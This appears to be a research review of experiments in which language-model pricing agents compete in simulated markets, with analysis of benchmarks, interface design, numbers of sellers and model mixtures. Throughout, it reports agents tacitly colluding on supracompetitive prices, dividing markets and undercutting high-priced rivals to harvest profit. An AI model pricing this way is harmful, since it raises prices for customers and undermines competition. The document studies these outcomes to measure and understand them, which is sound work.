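The way D-S-25 was chosen could explain part of its result. Bichler and colleagues picked it from ten configurations because it had the best learning scores when playing against itself, and those scores are better when play is close to equilibrium. But D-S-50 ended just as low, even though they chose it for high profits and prices after discarding the candidates with the worst learning scores.

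For patient firms, collusion is only a little harder to sustain with identical goods than in the logit duopoly, even though the slightest undercut wins every customer. When two firms both price at the ceiling, each earns 130 a period. A firm that undercuts earns almost 260 once, and then nothing if its rival prices at cost forever after. The firms can therefore sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with about 0.4 in the logit market. This market is a useful test because ordinary learning programs nearly always end up competing in it.

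### What standard learning programs do

In the tests described earlier, 25 of 28 pairings of standard programs ended in the competitive range. PPO maximizes profit accumulated over time, yet it ended there in five of its seven markets, so a long-run goal is not enough to produce high prices. Among the exceptions, two copies of UCB had a price index of 0.93, higher than the 0.85 of the P-R-1 pairs. UCB ignores its rival's prices, so a high index does not by itself show collusion.

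Some of these programs use the rival's price to calculate what each available price would have earned. Pairs of them settled in the competitive range within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned without this calculation took a median of about 640,000 periods. Information about rivals therefore made standard programs compete sooner, but the next experiments show that it had the opposite effect on language models.

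The opponent matters as well. Bichler and colleagues matched a P-R-1 agent with several opponents in the standard logit duopoly:

| Opponent | Runs | P-R-1 agent's price index | Opponent's price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another P-R-1 agent | 3 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| A rule that prices one step below the agent's last price | 2 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| A fixed price near the monopoly level | 3 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
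| Exp3, which learns only from its own profit | 3 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Regret matching, using the rival's price | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The fixed-price row tests the agent's competence in a way that the monopoly test could not. The opponent charged about 1.94 and never retaliated. The most profitable reply is about 1.67, a price index of 0.43, and the agent's average index was 0.44. It could evidently recognize a profitable undercut and choose the right size. It undercut far less against a copy of itself, so its high prices there are hard to attribute to poor arithmetic.

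The agent was also right to keep its price high against the undercutting rule, since a rival that always follows one step behind lets the agent set both prices. But the high prices disappeared against a program that calculated its best price from the agent's prices.

In the market for identical goods, D-S-25 agents did well against standard programs in a different way, mostly by charging less than opponents that were still experimenting. They took 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit over 2,000 periods. Market prices averaged 0.14 to 0.17 in the last tenth of these runs.

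### Which part of the interface matters

P-R-1 and D-S-50 differ in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Bichler and colleagues started from P-R-1 in the logit duopoly, changed one or more parts of the interface, and ran each version five times. The money columns below are totals per period for 100 potential customers.

| Change from P-R-1 | Price index | Both firms' profit | Consumer surplus |
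|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 67.4 | 33.7 |
| Choose one price from a menu of 21 | 1.09 | 67.3 | 31.2 |
| Give probabilities over the menu | 1.07 | 66.7 | 31.8 |
| Hide the rival's prices | 0.56 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Summarize the history | 0.53 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| Summarize and hide | 0.31 | 54.1 | 59.2 |
| Summarize, hide and give probabilities | 0.24 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| The same, deciding every 50 periods | 0.14 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
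| *Competitive benchmark* | 0 | 44.6 | 71.5 |
| *Monopoly benchmark* | 1 | 67.5 | 32.7 |

Changing only the form of the answer made little difference. Menu versions score slightly above 1 partly because Bichler and colleagues measured them against the menu's own benchmarks, 1.49 and 1.91. Changing the agent's information had a large effect. Hiding the rival's prices cut the index to a little over half of its original value, as did summarizing the history. Doing both cut it to about a third, roughly what the two cuts would produce if applied one after the other.

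The averages for the two single changes are almost equal, but the summary had the more reliable effect, with all five runs falling below the range of the unmodified agents. With the rival's prices hidden, the runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, so a study with one or two runs could have reported a result near either end of that range.

The summary probably lowers prices because it omits the order of events, even though the agent can still see its rival's average price. The table shows which prices have paid well, but not that the rival cut its price just after the agent did. An agent that can't see this retaliation has less reason to expect it. The amount of history seems to matter much less. When menu agents read only the last five periods in raw form, their index was 1.13, no lower than with 100 periods.

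The agents' notes partly support this explanation. With raw histories and visible rivals, 96 to 99 percent of the notes mentioned topics such as the rival's reactions, price wars or undercutting. With summaries and hidden rivals, only 3 to 6 percent did. When only one of these changes was made, the share was 82 percent with the summary and 45 percent with the rival's prices hidden, but prices were nearly the same, so counting mentions of the rival is a poor way to predict what an agent will charge.

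The low prices don't appear to come from confusion, because the agents that set them were close to the best they could do against each other in a single period. In the versions that combined a summary with hidden prices, the extra profit each firm could have made in one period by setting a better price, summed over the two firms, was between 0.8 and 2.8. The sum was about 14 to 18 in the unmodified version and the others with high prices.

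Deciding less often had no visible effect when agents kept the raw history and saw the rival's prices. When agents decided every 50 periods, the index was 1.00 or 1.04, depending on the form of the answer. These two figures are less certain than the rest because the 100-period outcome window contained only two decisions per agent.

### One agent holds the price up, another undercuts it

Competing firms may well choose different interfaces. Bichler and colleagues paired a P-R-1 agent with a D-S-1 agent, which reads a summary and gives probabilities but makes a new decision every period. The two agents sold identical goods for 300 periods.

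When each agent could see the other's prices, both moved to the top of the price range after about 45 periods. For the last 100 periods, the P-R-1 agent always charged the ceiling price of 0.36. The D-S-1 agent matched it in two thirds of those periods and charged one step less in the rest, when it won all the customers. The D-S-1 agent earned 66 percent of the combined profit. The P-R-1 agent still had some reason to keep its price at the ceiling, because it earned about 87 a period, while two firms in the competitive range earn at most 13 each.

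When the D-S-1 agent could not see its rival's prices, it could no longer set its own one step below them. It learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and it followed the P-R-1 agent's price upward while staying below it. The P-R-1 agent sometimes cut its price to win customers back, then raised it to the top again. In this run, the one with repeated cycles mentioned earlier, the market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. The D-S-1 agent took 71 percent of the profit, even though it had less information and could choose prices only from the menu.

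Bichler and colleagues call the pattern "anchor-and-harvest", in which one agent keeps or restores a high price and another sells just below it. The same agent can take either role. A P-R-1 agent also faced a P-S-1 agent, which names a single price but reads a summary. The P-S-1 agent took 86 percent of the profit when all prices were visible, but the P-R-1 agent took 75 percent when the P-S-1 agent could not see its rival's prices. The market price was similar in both cases, at 0.28 and 0.25.

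Each of these pairings ran only once, so chance could explain which agent came out ahead. But they show that hiding rivals' prices from one agent doesn't guarantee competition. An agent that would settle on prices near cost against a copy of itself can learn to charge much more when its competitor keeps prices high.

### When only one agent sees its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues tested unequal information in the logit duopoly with two patient DeepSeek agents. One agent received its rival's past prices, and the other received only its own results. The average price over ten runs was $1.576, 7 percent above the competitive price. When both agents had full information, the average was 22 percent above it.

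They had predicted a drop from a simple model in which retaliation follows a price cut only if the rival notices it. If the rival notices with probability ρ, high prices can last only if each firm's discount factor is at least

G / (G + ρL),

where G is the one-period gain from the cut and L is the profit lost in every period after cooperation ends. The less likely the rival is to notice, the more patient the firm must be to leave its price alone.

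In the standard duopoly at the monopoly price, G is about 7.4 and L about 11.5. The required discount factor is 0.39 if the rival always notices, 0.56 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. The agents' prompts gave them a discount factor of 0.95, so by this formula a rival that noticed only 4 percent of price cuts would still deter them.

The uninformed agent could have noticed far more than that, because demand in this market is not random. If both firms charge the monopoly price and one cuts to $1.66, the other's sales fall from 36.5 units to 21.6 although its own price hasn't changed, and only a price cut by the rival can explain the drop. The model therefore predicts the right direction but doesn't explain the size of the effect among agents that could draw this inference.

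The run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail points to a simpler explanation than secret cheating. The uninformed agent chose $1.60 in round 2, noted that it had no data on its rival, and cautiously left the price alone. The informed agent tried $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55. Against a rival that stays at $1.60, the most profitable price is about $1.53, and $1.55 earns practically the same. High prices never started in this run because one seller kept to its early guess and the other chose a nearly optimal price in response. The ten runs' average prices had a standard deviation of less than a cent, so the other runs may have gone much the same way.

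In the repeat with GPT-5-mini, the conclusion depends on whether collusion is measured by price or by profit. Unequal information lowered the average price from $2.312 to $2.087, or from 57 to 42 percent above the competitive price, and Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion. But both prices are above the monopoly price of $1.925. Two firms that steadily charged $2.312 would earn $23.9 each, compared with $31.8 each at $2.087, and their profit index would rise from 0.14 to 0.83. The lower price benefits customers, but it also brings the outcome closer to what a cartel would choose.

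### Random demand and unequal quality

Fish and colleagues also ran their experiment with random demand, where the value of buying nothing shifted slightly from period to period. GPT-4 agents still charged supracompetitive prices and earned supracompetitive profits with both prompt prefixes.

The test was mild. If both firms charge $1.80, the shocks move each firm's sales between about 39 and 42 units, whereas a ten-cent price cut by its rival would reduce a firm's sales from 41 to 34. The agents also saw every price their rival charged, so they never had to guess whether poor sales came from weak demand or a price cut. In theory, random demand makes collusion harder mainly when firms have to guess. A stronger test would use larger shocks and hide the rival's prices.

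In the runs with unequal quality, one firm's product was worth 75 cents more to every customer. Both firms again charged and earned more than in the Bertrand–Nash outcome. The firm with the better product charged the higher price, but this is weak evidence of collusion because it would do the same under competition.

The profits are more informative. As calculated earlier, the weaker firm would earn less under joint monopoly than under competition, but in these runs it earned more than its competitive profit. The agents seem to have raised both prices while keeping a gap between them, which benefits both firms but does not maximize their combined profit. A low profit index in such a market may therefore reflect the limits of what two separate firms would accept rather than a failure to coordinate.

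### Choosing quantities and dividing the market

When firms choose quantities, they can collude by each leaving one product to the other firm. Lin and colleagues found this kind of collusion in the two-product market described earlier, where each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The current version of the paper uses models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the measurement problem remains.

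The two measures are the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and the consumer-surplus ratio. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which for two firms runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. In the competitive outcome it is 0.54 rather than 0.5 because each firm sells more of the product it makes cheaply. The consumer-surplus ratio is customers' surplus divided by its competitive level, and it would be 0.67 under full collusion.

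In a GPT-4.1 run presented as typical, the concentration index was 1.0 for both products, so each firm had one product to itself. The consumer-surplus ratio was about 0.73. If both products cost the same, this implies a price of about 68.8, which is 9 percent above the competitive price of 63.3. Full collusion would raise the price by only 10.5 percent, so the increase is close to the maximum even though it is small compared with those in the logit duopoly. A study that reported only the average price would have missed that the firms had stopped competing.

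A profit index can also overstate harm to customers. Suppose the firms divide the products but keep total output, and therefore prices, at the competitive level. Each firm's profit rises from 1,444 to 1,711 because the lower-cost firm for each product now makes all of it. That is three quarters of the way to the 1,800 of full collusion, so the profit index is 0.75 even though customers pay the same as before. A study of this kind therefore needs to report market shares and consumer surplus together.

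Agents never returned to a product once they had dropped it, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of tacit collusion. If the other firm was making 60 units, a firm that returned could earn an extra 200 in that period by making 20. It would lose about 356 in every later period if its return ended the division of the market, so a patient firm would stay out. But an agent would also stay out if it had simply decided to make the product it makes most cheaply, without ever considering retaliation. Runs with similar costs are better evidence of collusion, because specialization then saves very little. GPT-4.1 also divided the market in a run where the costs were 49 and 50.

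Their statistical test compares the rounds of a single run with the competitive outcome, so it can show that this run was not competitive, but not how often markets end up divided. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later ran Cournot experiments in the same market, and severe collusion occurred in half of their 90 runs without rules against it. Division is therefore a common outcome in this market, but one of several.

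### Agents that can exchange messages

Most of these experiments let the agents communicate only through their prices or quantities. If agents can also send messages, high prices may come from an explicit agreement instead of tacit coordination. The benchmarks are the same in both cases, so researchers can't use the price index to tell which one occurred.

*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) includes both situations. Two firms, each with a unit cost of 2, sell similar products. The competitive price is 6 and the cartel price is 8. In one condition, the agents see only past prices. In another, each agent also has a persona, a character description meant to influence its decisions. In the last, the agents have personas and can discuss strategy. Neves and Bussmann ran the experiment in English and Portuguese with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian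 model.

Prices settled above the competitive level even when the agents could not talk. When they could talk, some of their messages expressed concern about collusion. Comparing the two conditions with personas isolates the effect of messages, since the condition without personas differs in two respects. A study that allows messages should publish them, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the agents agreed on a price.

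### Design facts to report

A study should state each of the following, because readers can't infer them from the model's name and the prompt. The effects come from particular models and markets, and some are based on very few runs.

| Design fact | Effect on prices seen so far |
|---|---|
| Raw or summarized history, and its length | Summaries lowered prices. Shortening a raw history to five periods did not. |
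| Which agents see their rivals' prices | Hiding them usually lowered prices, but the size of the effect varied greatly between runs. |
| A free choice of price, a menu, or probabilities | Little effect alone. Probabilities may lower prices slightly when agents also have summaries and can't see rivals' prices. |
| Periods between decisions | No clear effect with raw histories. Prices were lower with summaries and hidden rivals. |
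| The opponent's type and interface | P-R-1 prices stayed high against copies of the same agent but fell against programs that calculated their best price from the agent's prices. D-S-25 and D-S-50 agents ended in the competitive range against copies of themselves. |
| How similar the products are | P-R-1 prices stayed near the monopoly level even with identical goods. |
| The size of demand shocks, and whether the prompt mentions them | Small shocks left prices supracompetitive. |
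| Differences in quality | Both firms still charged more than their own competitive prices. |
| Price or quantity competition, and the number of products | With two products and a choice of quantities, firms often divided the market, which raised prices only modestly. |
| Any channel for messages | Prices were supracompetitive even without one. With one, they may reflect an explicit agreement. |

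## How the number of sellers changes the result

Adding a seller to a simulated market gives every firm one more rival to coordinate with, which economists have long expected to make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues trace this prediction to George Stigler's 1964 theory of oligopoly. The extra seller also changes both the competitive and monopoly price benchmarks. In the standard logit market, for example, a price of $1.45 is slightly below the competitive price with two sellers but 9 percent above it with four.

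### Benchmarks for two to five sellers

Solving the two markup equations for each market size gives these values, with profits per 100 potential customers:

| Sellers | p^N | p^M | Gap as a share of p^N | Nash profit per firm | Monopoly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 31% | 22.29 | 33.75 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 46% | 12.02 | 25.00 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 54% | 8.15 | 20.11 |
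| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 60% | 6.15 | 16.94 |

The competitive price, p^N, falls as sellers are added because each firm has a smaller share of the market and so adds a smaller markup. Adding a third seller lowers it by ten cents, but adding a fifth lowers it by only two. No number of sellers could push it below $1.25, the price a tiny firm would charge.

The monopoly price rises with the number of sellers because each new product suits some customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, so a joint owner can charge more before customers stop buying. With three sellers and a price of $2.00, each of the three products has a weight of 1, the same as buying nothing, so a quarter of the customers buy nothing. The monopolist's equation then gives 1 + 0.25/0.25 = 2.00, which confirms the three-seller price.

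When goods are identical, adding a seller gives customers no new product to choose, so the competitive and monopoly price benchmarks stay the same, apart from the effects of restricting prices to a grid.

### How patient the firms must be

Economists usually make the prediction precise with the grim-trigger threshold, the lowest discount factor at which firms will keep the monopoly price. A firm that holds its price earns the monopoly profit π^M in every period, while one that cuts earns a higher profit π^D once and the Nash profit π^N from then on. With a discount factor of δ, holding is worth π^M/(1 − δ) and cutting is worth π^D + δπ^N/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when δ is no lower than

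δ* = (π^D − π^M) / (π^D − π^N).

With identical goods, a firm that slightly undercuts its n − 1 rivals earns n times its share of the cartel's profit for one period and nothing afterwards. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, as mentioned earlier, and 0.8 for five.

In the logit market a price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers, so the thresholds are lower:

| Sellers | Best price for a firm that cuts | Its profit that period | Gain from cutting | Loss in each later period | δ* |
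|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 37.4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 35.5 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 34.3 | 17.4 | 10.8 | 0.62 |

The threshold rises with the number of sellers mainly because a price cut becomes more profitable, while the later loss changes much less. In a duopoly, the best cut raises a firm's profit by 22 percent for one period. With five sellers, it doubles the profit, because the firm starts with only a fifth of the cartel's customers and can win over many of the rest.

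The profit from cutting the price has to be calculated at the firm's most profitable price. Keppo and colleagues use the same formula in their two-seller theory, but they allow a firm that cuts to choose only the Nash price. In the standard duopoly this would give a threshold of 0.21 instead of 0.39, because a firm that drops all the way to $1.473 lowers its margin more than it needs to.

The thresholds are a weak guide to what LLM pricing agents will do. Keppo and colleagues gave their patient agents a discount factor of 0.95, and by this formula, more than 80 sellers that patient could sustain the monopoly price. Collusion below the monopoly price requires even less patience. Five firms that all charge $1.60 get half of the possible gain in profit and need a discount factor of only 0.30.

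If prices fall when patient agents face a fourth or fifth rival, the cause is more probably difficulty coordinating than impatience. Patient firms could sustain many different prices, and each new seller has to arrive at the same one as the others without any discussion.

### From two to five DeepSeek agents

Keppo and colleagues tested the prediction by adding sellers to their market of patient DeepSeek agents, with ten runs at each market size. The two-seller row below is the patient pair from the competence checks. The last three columns use the benchmarks for each row's number of sellers, and the final column assumes that every firm steadily charged the price shown.

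| Sellers | Price | Reported elevation | Corrected elevation | Price index | Implied profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Keppo and colleagues divide by the duopoly's competitive price, $1.47, at every market size, so their reported price elevations are too low for three or more sellers. The error grows as the true competitive price falls. It matters most with five sellers, where it reduces a 15 percent elevation to a reported 3 percent, making the prices look like ordinary competition.

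Even 15 percent is probably too low. None of the five-seller runs met the convergence rule, so that row uses the lowest final price in each run, and the average price must have been at least that high. For example, if the five prices were evenly spread over ten cents, the average would be $1.564 and the price index would be 0.32.

Several of the paper's conclusions still hold after the correction. Four sellers charged 37 cents less than three, a large gap given that the standard deviation across runs was under two cents in both markets. Five sellers probably charged less than four, although the two figures measure different things. In the four-seller run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the cheapest seller's price moved between $1.58 and $1.62, above the five-seller minimum of $1.514.

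The claim that collusion fails to emerge with five sellers is based on the convergence rule and does not hold for prices. The rule is harder to meet with more sellers, even if their strategies stay the same. Suppose each seller independently has a 1 in 200 chance of straying from the common price in any period. The chance that no seller strays for 100 periods is then 37 percent with two sellers and only 8 percent with five.

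The same problem affects the finding that extra sellers delay collusion. Runs took 195 periods on average with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. The jump at four is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the rule. Chance could easily explain the difference between two and three sellers.

Prices were highest with three sellers, so collusion did not weaken steadily as sellers were added. Customers were worse off with three sellers than with two, even after counting the benefit of having a third product to choose from. At the average prices, consumer surplus per 100 potential customers was about 42 with two sellers, 35 with three and 73 with four, which is slightly more than two fully competitive sellers would provide.

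Whether four sellers colluded less than two depends on the measure. Their corrected elevations are almost the same, at 23 and 22 percent, but the four sellers covered a much smaller part of the distance to the monopoly price, which is what the index measures. The elevation better reflects how much customers overpaid compared with competition, while the index better reflects how close the firms came to acting as a single firm.

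The perfect score with three sellers should be interpreted with caution because the exact monopoly price in that market is $2.00, a round number. One agent's stated reason for charging $2.00, that it matched competitors' prices and avoided unnecessary changes, would apply equally well to any other round number. The currency scales that Fish and colleagues use would help show whether agents are drawn to the monopoly price or to round numbers. At α = 3.2, the three-seller monopoly price is $6.40, and agents drawn to round numbers might stop at $6.00 or $7.00 instead.

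A second check would be to repeat the control with short-sighted agents at each market size. Keppo and colleagues ran it only with two sellers, where it produced the competitive price almost exactly. Five short-sighted agents should settle near $1.31. If they settled at $1.50 instead, the patient agents' high prices would be weak evidence of collusion, because this model might just have trouble finding the best price against four rivals at once.

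### Two and three sellers with other models

Two other studies did not find the rise from two to three sellers. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the agents used a smaller DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 periods, all starting near the competitive price, and the averages cover the whole run. With a plain instruction to maximize profit, the average price was 1.669 with two sellers and 1.551 with three, and the reported profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.15.

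When the prompt told the agents to collude, adding a third seller made no clear difference. The average price was 1.782 with two sellers and 1.832 with three. This fits the idea that extra sellers mainly make it harder to start cooperating, because agents told to raise prices together don't have to work out that their rivals might do the same. The starting price may also matter. Agents that start near the competitive price have to raise prices together, while some agents in Keppo and colleagues' markets started far above the monopoly price and then lowered their prices.

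For three sellers, the study changed the demand formula to keep both reference prices about where they had been, raising product quality from 2 to 3 and μ from 0.25 to 0.315. The competitive price stays at 1.47. But if the value of buying nothing is still zero, the joint-monopoly price rises to about 2.85, because customers value the products much more than buying nothing.

The reported profit indices don't fit that benchmark. Three firms charging a steady 1.832 would have an index of about 0.33, but the paper reports 0.64 for that average price. Either the formula included another change or the monopoly benchmark is wrong, so the prices are safer to compare than the indices. Even the price comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sellers, since a higher μ also makes the products less alike. Keeping demand unchanged and recomputing the benchmarks is simpler.

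Lee and Park recomputed the benchmarks for three sellers, using a competitive price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00. They ran eight models in both market sizes, with every seller in a market using the same model. The three-seller results come from six runs per model, three with each of two prompts. The table gives the profit index and the equivalent profit relative to the Nash level.

| Model | Index, 2 sellers | Index, 3 sellers | Profit against Nash, 2 sellers | Profit against Nash, 3 sellers |
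|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.359 | +50% | +39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.271 | +29% | +29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.185 | +19% | +20% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | 0.096 | +9% | +10% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | −0.548 | −15% | −59% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | −0.684 | −42% | −74% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | −0.585 | −58% | −63% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | −1.573 | −113% | −170% |

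All four models with a positive index scored much lower with three sellers, but this is not clear support for the standard prediction. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B earned about the same percentage above Nash profit in both markets. Their indices fell because full collusion would raise profit 108 percent above the Nash level with three sellers, against 51 percent with two, so their gains were a smaller share of what was possible. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped on both measures, and its three-seller runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.69 under one of the prompts.

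The conversion matters even more for the negative scores. Lee and Park describe Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 8B as less destructive with three sellers because their indices moved closer to zero. Yet firms that earn exactly nothing have an index of −1.95 in the duopoly and −0.93 with three sellers, so the same zero profit gets a milder score in the larger market. Llama's average loss per firm grew from about $2.90 to $8.40 per 100 potential customers. If its sellers all charged the same price, that price fell from roughly 94 cents to 75 cents, on a unit cost of $1.

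Two features of Lee and Park's design could also affect the comparison with Keppo and colleagues. Their agents saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit, while the DeepSeek agents had up to 100 periods of history. The index averages over all 300 rounds, so a market that reaches high prices more slowly scores lower even if it ends at the same level.

Neither study tests more than three sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, discussed in the next section, shows that some models can keep more than 70 percent of the possible gain in four-seller markets. But it has no matching two-seller markets, so it can't show the effect of adding sellers.

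### Q-learning programs and people

Older pricing programs and human subjects offer a rough comparison for language-model agents. Calvano and colleagues varied the number of firms in their Q-learning experiments, and Keppo and colleagues report that the collusive result held.

Adding a firm makes the learning task much larger for Q-learning programs. Each program's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to 50,625 with three and 759,375 with four. A drop in prices could therefore come from incomplete learning as well as from weaker collusion. Language models have no such table to fill, but each added rival's prices make their prompts longer.

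*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports the best-known human evidence. As Keppo and colleagues note, its laboratory experiments found that collusion gets harder with more competitors. DeepSeek agents show a similar pattern, with prices that fall sharply when the number of sellers rises from three to four.

The subjects in those experiments, however, chose quantities rather than prices. A firm's best price usually goes up when its rivals raise theirs, but when rivals cut their output, its best response is usually to produce more, which works against the cartel. A result about the number of firms in one kind of market may therefore not carry over to the other.

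In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose output and investment for five firms of unequal size in a quantity-setting market. Average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash level across three experiments. The four largest firms, which together held 95 percent of the market, produced less than their Nash quantities. The smallest produced more than its Nash quantity, so it benefited from the high price without helping to maintain it. The paper interprets this as the small firm judging that it was too minor to upset the arrangement, but a firm that cared only about the current period would also produce more when others cut back.

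## How the choice and mixture of models change the result

The same market and instructions can produce near-monopoly profits with one language model and losses with another. In Lee and Park's duopoly experiment, the profit index ranged from 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to −2.20 for Llama-3.1 8B. The choice of model also mattered more than the prompt in their three-seller markets. The models' average scores spanned almost two points of the index, while switching between the two prompts changed the score by less than 0.35 for seven of the eight models.

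The sellers in all of those markets were copies of one model. Real competitors may buy their pricing software from vendors that use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) compares the two situations.

### Four models in eleven kinds of market

The study used four sellers and the usual logit demand, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Its models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. Each was its company's cheapest model and ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The agents received a shortened version of the P1 prompt, a table of the last 20 periods, and a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each from the previous period.

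There were eleven market compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods, for a total of 176,000 pricing decisions across all eleven.

| Model used by all four sellers | Profit index | 95% interval | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.87 | 2.29 |
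| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.45 | 1.51 |
| GPT | −0.15 | −0.45 to 0.17 | 2.62 |

Claude markets usually settled within 15 periods on one price between 1.75 and 2.25. DeepSeek markets split into two groups. Half of them ended between 1.21 and 1.43, close to the competitive price, and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2. The first ten DeepSeek runs averaged 0.04 and the next ten 0.43, so a ten-run study could have called this model either competitive or moderately collusive. (The GPT markets are the ones that drifted above the monopoly price.)

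The difference between Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance. Both scored significantly higher than DeepSeek and GPT, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Opening prices

In the first period, an agent has no history to use. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50 (220 out of 220 for each model). DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87, both with wide variation.

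The two fixed openings are well above the monopoly price, so prices in these markets had to come down. They fell during the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped. Gemini changed its price in half of periods 2 to 30 but in only 8 percent of later ones, and Claude's rate dropped from 27 to 3 percent. The final price therefore depended on where the agents started and how soon they stopped changing prices, so a score near 1 doesn't show that they had worked out the monopoly price.

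Copies of Gemini or Claude also start at the same price without coordinating, so none of them faces a cheaper rival in the first period. DeepSeek sellers start at different prices, and the cheaper ones immediately take customers from the rest. This may be one reason prices fell further in their markets. But opening prices don't fully explain the difference, since DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average and ended 40 cents lower. DeepSeek kept adjusting its prices for longer, changing them in 27 percent of periods after the 30th.

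The opening prices may come from the prompt, which limits prices to between 0 and 5. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is exactly the midpoint. If raising the upper limit to 8 moved that price to 4.00, part of Claude's apparent tendency to collude would come from the limit, which affects neither benchmark. Researchers could test this by changing the limit or by setting the first period's prices themselves.

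### Mixed markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* measures the effect of mixing models by comparing a mixed market's profit index with the average index of the same models in single-model markets. The last column of this table averages prices in the same way.

| Models | Profit index, mixed | Profit index, average alone | p-value | Corrected p-value | Price, mixed | Price, average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
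| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.211 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.049 | 0.245 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.740 | 0.873 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.131 | 0.393 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.091 | 0.363 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.437 | 0.873 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

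The profit index averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The two-model markets with Gemini scored above the average of their models, and those without it scored below. The paper's explanation is that Gemini starts with the highest prices and stops adjusting them while they are still high, and its partner then settles at high prices too. In the all-model runs, where Gemini was only one of four sellers, the others pulled the price down, and half of the runs ended near the competitive outcome.

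The evidence for any single mixture is weak. Seven comparisons have roughly a 30 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" effect by luck. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. None of the seven effects remains significant after this correction in the permutation test, the paper's main test.

The paper also uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranking of runs instead of their averages. On this test, it reports that the drop in the all-model market remains significant after correction (p = 0.049). Based on the paper's figures, the increase for Gemini and Claude should also remain significant, because its uncorrected p-value of 0.003 is the smallest of the seven. The Gemini and GPT result is too unstable to interpret, because mixing appeared to lower the index by 0.30 in the first ten runs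 and raise it by 0.43 in the next ten.

Mixing models has a large effect on customers that the profit index does not measure. In all seven mixtures, the average price was lower than the average for the same models alone. The consumer-surplus index, which is 0 at monopoly and 1 under competition, averaged 0.55 in the mixed markets and 0.17 in the single-model ones. Most of this difference comes from markets with GPT, whose sellers charge far too much when they have only each other to follow. Even the two Gemini mixtures that raised profits the most did not raise prices. Part of their profit gain came from fewer runs getting stuck at unprofitably high prices.

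Only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT seller converged, compared with 102 of 120 without one. The paper concludes that GPT's instability spreads to its rivals, but the convergence rule can't show this. GPT changed its price in 23 percent of later periods, or about 11 of the last 50, and a market counts as not converged if even one seller changes its price in more than five of those 50.

### Who earns the profit

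When one model keeps its price high and another charges slightly less, the one charging less usually earns more. In the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller 25.0 of every 100 potential customers and each Gemini seller 19.6. The extra sales outweigh the lower margin, so a DeepSeek seller earns $19.7 and a Gemini seller $16.7. The profit gap in the actual runs was about the same size. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, less in one, and the same in the other five.

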